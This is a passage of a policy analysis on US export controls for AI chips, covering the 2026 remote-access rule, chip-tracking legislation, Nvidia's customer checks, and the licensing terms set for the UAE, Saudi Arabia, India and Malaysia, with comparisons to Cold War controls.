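A chip does the same arithmetic whether it is training a model to write advertisements or to pick military targets. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to examine the programs and training data, which are among a company's most closely guarded secrets. Even then, the inspector might not learn the model's purpose, because a general model can serve both and its owner may not decide how to use it until after training. American officials had the same trouble distinguishing civilian from military use with booking records in Moscow and airflow calculations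 in Brazil.

Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, on terms that include a ban on military use. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the licence requirements are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

Renting makes verification harder, because the location checks can all succeed while the real user is somewhere else. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre. The serial numbers match, the chips answer a nearby server within a millisecond, and the Malaysian owner has no connection with China. The company sends its data over the network and downloads a trained model. IST calls this kind of remote access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens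 controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms.

When customers rent AI chips through the cloud, the cloud company is the only party well placed to notice misuse. It knows who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, although its customer may be a reseller acting for someone else. It usually knows much less about what the programs do, so it can check who is using the chips far better than what they are using them for. It also loses money whenever it turns a customer away.

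### The remote access rule

For years this was legal. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the American law firm Wiley. Congress considered several remedies in 2026, including the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS.

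BIS acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Another law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how it works. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, chiefly China. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers a data centre that takes on such customers later, whether or not its owner was party to the original sale.

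"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A data centre with 10,000 H200s could therefore rent more than 7 percent of its capacity to Chinese companies without a licence.

Operators must count data centres that work as one system together, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Chinese companies could presumably still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would be of limited use for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

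The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. To apply the exception, a data centre has to know what its customer is computing, so BIS has in effect asked private companies to verify use. The rest of the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check ownership for direct and indirect Chinese control.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January. In the meantime Nvidia has added requirements of its own:

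- In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.
- It also demands lists of their customers before it allocates chips, as Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays from The Information.
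- On 30 November it began to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, which is free, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports.
- It will also send people to check chips on site, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The customer lists are the most directly relevant to remote access. The revenue test is crude because a company that gets 49 percent of its revenue from China passes it.

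### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make the Commerce Department verify where exported chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted a chip.

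How well verification works would depend largely on which mechanism the department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, lists the options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip. A company's own statement would be little better than the end-use certificates of the 1950s. The bill would apply equally to buyers in Germany and Malaysia, whereas most Cold War checks fell on countries outside CoCom.

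The act was not yet law in early December. Its supporters want to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and says that the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. A companion bill would write limits on remote access into law.

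### Private auditors

Avellar assumes that BIS will not have enough staff to check millions of chips, even with the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. One proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors to visit data centres, direct the video calls and examine ownership records. Researchers at IAPS describe the idea in a separate report, but no such accreditation existed when Avellar wrote in July 2026.

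An auditor hired by the seller or the buyer may overlook problems because it wants to be hired again, so BIS would have to be willing to withdraw accreditation from firms that did. Computer exporters who monitored their own customers in the 1990s had a similar conflict of interest, and so do Nvidia's new inspectors, because Nvidia may lose a customer for each chip they report missing. An independent auditor would be an improvement on sellers checking their own customers. Buyers might also be more willing to admit a private firm than an American official, though Washington would still decide which firms were qualified.

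### What chip makers and buyers object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, replied in November that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require foreign customers to use location software is better evidence that tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate, but it does not show that tracking would find chips held by smugglers.

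Foster wants to go much further than measuring delay and require a licence to operate an advanced chip, which the chip would have to confirm before it could connect. Blocking an unlicensed chip is easier than blocking a forbidden calculation, which the Pentagon's task force found impractical in 1975, but the owner would still have the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it.

Chip makers also fear losing exports. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, answered in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up licences and open new markets. They develop tracking technology and said openly that they would profit. As with earlier checks, better verification would help only buyers who otherwise face refusal or delay, not those in countries that need no licence. Foreign cloud companies have already complained that Nvidia's revenue test "will definitely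 hurt business".

Buyer states have a different complaint, which is that verification infringes their sovereignty. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft BIS rule that would have tied licences to the size of a purchase. It describes American officials entering foreign data centres and reading their operating logs, and concludes that the buildings would become something like American enclaves. Cloud companies would have to hand over customer information or go without chips. Fudan, as a Chinese university, has reason to stress the point, and the administration withdrew the draft in March 2026. But cloud companies now face much the same choice because Nvidia demands customer lists, and India made a very similar sovereignty argument about its Cray supercomputer.

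Measuring signal delay partly meets this objection, because it shows roughly where a chip is without revealing anything about its work or requiring foreigners to enter the building. The host government could run the landmark servers and pass on the results, much as Danish customs officers once confirmed deliveries, but the US government would then have to trust the host's clocks. The method also does not solve the problem of rented computing power, which is what prompts the demands for customer data.

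The November rule gave some governments another grievance. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, but exempts American-owned companies if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can get without one. BIS added that it might impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

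Chatham House's strongest point is that American policy is unstable. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and its successor abandoned it four months later. In 2026, Washington proposed the tiered draft and dropped it within weeks, then added the five countries to the licensing list that November. A government that admits inspectors or lets its companies share customer data can't easily undo either, while Washington can change what it gives in return by issuing a new rule.

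## AI chip agreements with the Gulf states, India and Southeast Asia

Cold War buyers mostly bargained over one machine or one class of goods at a time. Since January 2025 the United States has tried to set terms for AI chips country by country, and has changed them several times.

### The tiers of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Companies in 18 allied countries, including Sweden and Finland, could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. The middle group covered nearly every other country, including India, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Israel, the Gulf states, and two of the Cold War neutrals, Switzerland and Austria.

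A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 chips through 2027, counted in H100s, then Nvidia's standard AI processor. Verification could raise that allowance. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with American practice could double its allowance to 100,000. A company whose data centres met American security and reporting standards could apply for its own allowance of up to about 320,000. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the country's allowance.

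The tiers set out the rewards for verification more plainly than any earlier American scheme. The 5(k) benefits of the 1980s offered shorter waits and fewer applications. Under the tiers, a single company that accepted the standards could have bought more than six times as many chips as its whole country could buy without them.

Nobody found out whether buyers would have taken the offer, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement followed protests that Morrison Foerster attributes to industry and to American partners and allies. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026. The withdrawal ended both the national limits and the route to larger allowances. American officials again required licences only for countries in certain groups, chiefly those that raised military or missile concerns. The Gulf states were in those groups, while India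 and Malaysia were not. From May 2025 a Malaysian company could therefore buy without a licence, while an Emirati one had to apply. By the end of 2026 their positions had largely reversed.

### The Gulf approvals

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), made its first concession before the large chip export approvals. In 2024, while Microsoft was arranging to invest $1.5 billion in it, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and gave up its Chinese investments. Sweden and Switzerland similarly had to limit their dealings with the Soviet bloc in 1951.

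On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell-generation Nvidia GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch 2025) reports that BIS was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. That wording does not specify whether officials would count chips on site or check who was using them.

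A Blackwell chip has more than twice the processing power of an H100, so each approval covered more computing power than the basic allowance that the tier rule had set for a whole country. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sales as a regulatory precedent. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador called the decision a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership" and listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. Investment was plainly part of what the Emirates gave in return for the chips.

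In July 2026 the Emirates moved much further ahead. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule by which BIS moved the country into a favoured licensing group. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted certain buyers, with no limit on quantity:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
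- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the country can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says it weighs an applicant's record and ability to comply.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. None of the Cold War agreements with Sweden, Switzerland or India required the buyer to change nationality. American courts and officials could reach G42 and Core42 much more easily if they were American companies, which may be more useful to Washington than periodic inspections.

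BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the local authorities. Its reasons for upgrading the country's export control classification included improved Emirati export controls, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that year. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision with Washington's strategy towards Iran. The Emirati government welcomed the new status (Ata, 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*).

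BIS expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year and valued the saving in paperwork at only $950. The main benefit for an approved buyer was being able to plan a data centre without wondering whether Washington would license the next shipment.

The exemption does not override American rules on particular end uses and end users, and BIS wrote its November rule on remote access as one of these. G42 can buy any number of chips without a licence, but it would presumably need one to buy chips for a data centre that rented more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

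### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The withdrawal of the tiers also left some exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023 American rules had required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company was. The tier rule then added a worldwide requirement, and when BIS stopped enforcing it, these exporters asked whether BIS had suspended the older requirement too.

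On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exports of advanced chips could still need a license. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains that the suspension covered only controls based on the chips' destination. An exporter therefore cannot rely on the buyer's address to rule out a license requirement, and the article gives Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia as examples.

Suppose that in June 2026 two companies, one owned by a family in Kuala Lumpur and the other by a parent company in Shenzhen, each ordered 1,000 chips for the same data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The family's company could buy them without a licence, but the Shenzhen company's subsidiary had to apply for one.

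Exporters had to do the checking, mostly from ownership records, and the guidance gave the Malaysian government no role. The guidance also did not stop the Shenzhen company from renting the family's chips. BIS addressed that gap only with its November rule on remote access.

### India

The tier rule would have put India under the same national limit as any other middle-tier country, despite two decades of improving relations. When BIS dropped the rule, India had no national limit. Washington had already removed India from the country groups that raised proliferation concerns, and in 2018 placed it in the favoured group that the Emirates joined in 2026. The November 2026 rule did not add India to the licensing list. An Indian-owned company can therefore order 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips without applying for a US licence, provided it does not plan to rent too many of them to Chinese customers.

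Most conditions on such a purchase come from the seller. Nvidia demands customer lists and location software from cloud companies in India, as it does elsewhere. American officials can also ask for a visit under the 2004 arrangement.

In February 2026 the United States and India said in a joint trade statement that they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including graphics processors for data centres. India has much better access than when a university in Bangalore waited two years for a Cray supercomputer, though inspections probably contributed little to this.

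The access is also easy to withdraw, because under the November rule the Commerce Secretary can add any country to the licensing list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### Malaysia

Malaysia had the same freedom as India until November 2026 and used it to build a large data centre industry. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in Malaysian data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

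Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips in July 2025, before BIS published its rule. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported joint efforts with Singapore and the United States.

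The American rule followed within days and required licences for Malaysia and four other countries. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked Washington to explain the requirements so that it could notify 117 approved data centre projects. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them services.

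According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had already given this position to President Trump, the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative.

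Anwar was talking mostly about chips that leave Malaysian factories, and the November rule covers chips imported for Malaysian data centres, so his answer does not show how Malaysia would respond if Washington asked it to help exclude Chinese tenants. It does suggest that he would resist a general ban on Chinese business.

The table gives each buyer's position in early December 2026. For every buyer, Chinese ownership or large rentals to Chinese companies would add a separate licence requirement.

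| Buyer | Licence for leading chips | Quantity | Main conditions | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies in the UAE | Not needed | No limit | Exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 | BIS officer, with Emirati authorities |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Security and reporting requirements | BIS |
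| Indian-owned companies | Not needed | No limit | Mostly the seller's own terms | Seller, with American visits if Delhi cooperates |
| Malaysian-owned companies | Needed since 19 November 2026 | Set case by case | Set in each licence | BIS and the seller; Malaysia plans its own monitoring |
| American-owned companies in Malaysia | Not needed | No limit | Exporter files reports | Mainly the exporter |

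### Supply pressure and licensing rewards

Washington's treatment of Malaysia resembles its treatment of Sweden and Switzerland in 1951, when it held up licences until both governments tightened their controls. In addition to delays, BIS has now threatened countries that tolerate evasion with a lower status under American export rules, and individual companies with placement on the Entity List.

Malaysia has also made concessions in the same order as the European neutrals, which found it fairly easy to stop re-exporting Western goods and much harder to limit their own trade with the Soviet bloc. Malaysia's trade ministry says the country will not be "a channel to circumvent export controls", but Anwar refuses to shut out Chinese investors. Finland took a similar position throughout the 1950s and kept its supplies because American officials feared driving it towards Moscow.

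The United States needs Malaysia's consent less than it needed Switzerland's in 1951, when the goods it worried about included Swiss machines whose export only the Swiss government could stop. A Chinese company renting computing power in Johor is using American chips, so BIS can act against the data centre without an agreement with the Malaysian government.

The Emirates, by contrast, received easier licensing in return for better controls, an arrangement similar to the 5(k) benefits. The 5(k) benefits lost value whenever Congress relaxed the rules for everyone, whereas the Emirati exemption became more valuable four months after it began, when BIS imposed licence requirements on five other countries, some of which compete for the same data centres.

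The risk of diversion does not fully explain which countries the United States pressured and which it rewarded. Singapore has long been a close US security partner and has a developed export control system, yet BIS put it on the November list. The Emirates also pose a risk, and BIS still worries that smugglers will exploit their transport links. The Megaspeed case counted against Singapore, but the war with Iran and the Emirates' investments probably account for much of the remaining difference in treatment.

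### Host-run and foreign-run checks

If Malaysia passes its monitoring law, its officials will do work that Yugoslavia's Chamber of Foreign Commerce and Danish customs officers did for earlier exporters. Unlike American officers, they can enter a data centre in Johor under local law, demand its tenancy contracts and electricity records, and punish its owner. Buyers may also find inspection by Malaysians less humiliating than inspection by Americans.

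The first difficulty is that the United States and Malaysia want to prevent different things, and honest officials may lack the legal power to stop a transaction, as in Austria in the 1950s. Malaysian officials can already prosecute someone who ships chips to China without a permit. But a Shanghai company that rents computing power in Malaysia is an ordinary customer there, unless the new law makes it an offence to serve such companies. Malaysia might therefore run an excellent inspection service and still not collect the information Washington most wants.

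The other difficulty is financial. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. He spoke anonymously and has an obvious interest in the subject, but if he is even roughly right, strict enforcement would hurt an industry that the government has spent years attracting. Washington would probably want to check Malaysia's findings independently. Malaysia could give American officials copies of its records, as the Swiss did with their export licences, so that they could compare them with Nvidia's sales without visiting.

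BIS kept responsibility for monitoring the 2025 Gulf approvals. G42 and Humain each had to account for up to 35,000 chips, presumably in a few large buildings, so a handful of officers could monitor them more easily than chips spread across Malaysia's 117 projects.

### A smaller machine under guard, or free use

India got its first Cray by accepting a model with one processor instead of two and letting American officials monitor it. China's position in 2026 is the closest equivalent, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers certain older chips, such as the H200, while Blackwell chips remain unavailable to China. Washington limited the quantity of chips for the Gulf companies rather than the quality, so they got Blackwell chips.

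Limiting a buyer's total computing power makes technical sense. A weaker Cray limited what India's weather centre could calculate because the centre had only one. A company with weaker AI chips can recover much of the difference by buying more and linking them together, although this takes more electricity and networking equipment, so an exporting government has to limit the total. The limit on remote access follows the same reasoning.

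Monitoring users is harder at a commercial data centre than it was at India's weather centre, which had one purpose. A commercial data centre serves outside customers who log in from other cities, so Israel's open university network is a closer parallel.

The July rule comes close to allowing the Emirates free use of AI chips. Emirati armed forces can receive them without a licence, and BIS lifted some of its missile-related restrictions on the country at the same time. The rule has no equivalent of the ban that kept India's aircraft engineers from using the country's weather-forecasting Cray. The Emirates and India differed far more in their relations with Washington than in how easily inspectors could observe their work.

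### Turning to other suppliers

Cold War buyers who disliked American conditions often bought from Japan or West Germany, and some European manufacturers removed American parts from their products. Removing American parts is now much harder because, as Morrison Foerster point out, the new control on remote access does not exempt products with only a small share of them. If a Malaysian company builds one covered American chip into its own server, the chip stays under that control. BIS also claims authority over many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

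Buyers can still replace American chips with Chinese ones. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use about 3,000 units of Ascend equipment, which runs on AI processors made by the Chinese company Huawei. The minister's office withdrew the statement the next day. A week earlier BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The episode is weak evidence about what Malaysians preferred, but it suggests that their government thought the equipment was not worth displeasing the United States.

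Anwar said much the same in December 2026. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, an argument a Swiss manufacturer might have made about American machinery in 1951. He cited a $15 billion project by Google.

India is less likely to turn to Huawei, given its border dispute with China and its restrictions on Chinese technology. It also could not easily repeat what it did with PARAM, because an AI cluster needs advanced chips, and their designer has to find an advanced factory willing to make them. American rules apply to many of those factories.

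### Where the comparison fails

A verification method that worked for one Cray in one building cannot simply be repeated for AI chips, because the scale is so much larger. Malaysia's 117 data centres could draw up to 23,500 megawatts of electricity. If a tenth of that supplied AI chips, at about 2 kilowatts each with cooling, Malaysia would have more than a million chips. This is only an illustration, since many of the projects are unfinished and much of the capacity will serve other purposes, but BIS makes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year worldwide.

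Most Cold War buyers wanted computers for their own work, so remote use was a minor issue for them. A Malaysian data centre, however, buys chips to rent them to others. American conditions on who may use the chips therefore limit whom the company can do business with, and it may lose its best customers even if it never breaks a rule. In the 1950s, exporters like the Swedish bearing maker SKF faced this kind of loss, but importers of American machines rarely did.

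The United States also has less influence over the main rival supplier than it did in the Cold War. When Komatsu took Caterpillar's Soviet customers, Japan was an ally and a member of CoCom, so American officials could at least argue with its delegates in Paris. The main rival today is China, the target of the controls, and no committee of allies could persuade Beijing to stop Huawei from exporting.

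A body like CoCom could still matter for controls on the machines used to make chips. Chinese companies need machines from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries to make advanced chips, and the fewer machines they get, the fewer chips they can offer to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their controls on these machines in 2023 under American pressure, but they did it through separate national rules, without a shared list that binds all suppliers or a standing committee to settle disputes.

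Nvidia's lead partly makes up for the lack of a committee like CoCom. As long as nobody outside the United States sells comparable chips in quantity, Washington can set terms alone, as it did with Switzerland in 1951. The Cold War record suggests that Washington would lose this advantage if Nvidia lost its lead.

### Larger sales or lost buyers

The United Arab Emirates is the best evidence that checks can lead to larger sales. Washington approved a limited number of chips for G42 with security and reporting conditions, and eight months later it removed the limit. BIS cited the UAE's export controls as one reason. If a first sale shows that the buyer keeps its promises, the exporting government has good reason to approve a larger one.

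Saudi Arabia complicates that account. Humain received the same quantity as G42 on the same day, on conditions that the Commerce Department described in the same words, but it did not benefit from the July rule. If reporting and security measures had been enough, the two companies should have advanced together. Perhaps G42 complied better, or Emirati customs officers are more effective, but the Emirates had also just helped the United States in a war. The conditions may have been necessary for the upgrade, but they were probably not sufficient.

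The more likely a buyer is to be refused without checks, the more it gains from accepting them. Emirati companies faced a considerable chance of refusal in 2025 because they needed a licence for every large order, so accepting conditions was clearly worthwhile. Indian companies need no licence, so an Indian offer to admit more inspectors would burden them without bringing more chips. Malaysian companies also needed no licence until 19 November. They may now gain from checks, but only because Washington now requires a licence, which the checks would help them get.

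The case that American conditions drive buyers away rests mainly on reports from Malaysia. On 13 November, two days before BIS released the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. Lenders were reacting to uncertainty, which earlier buyers had found more damaging than inspections. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers would struggle most. The former project manager thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

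Those losses come mostly from excluding Chinese customers, which was the rule's purpose. Better inspection would not prevent them, because a data centre that satisfied every inspector would still lose its Chinese tenants above the limit. It could help Malaysian companies that serve other customers and now wait for licences because of what their neighbours may have done.

There is little sign so far that Malaysian buyers are turning to Chinese chips. The more immediate competition comes from American cloud companies in Johor, which do not need the licences that their Malaysian rivals have to wait for. American firms were the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in 2026, with about RM60 billion in approved projects. If this difference lasts, customers who want leading chips will have a reason to rent from American firms, and Malaysia could end up with more chips in the country but fewer under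 its own companies' control.
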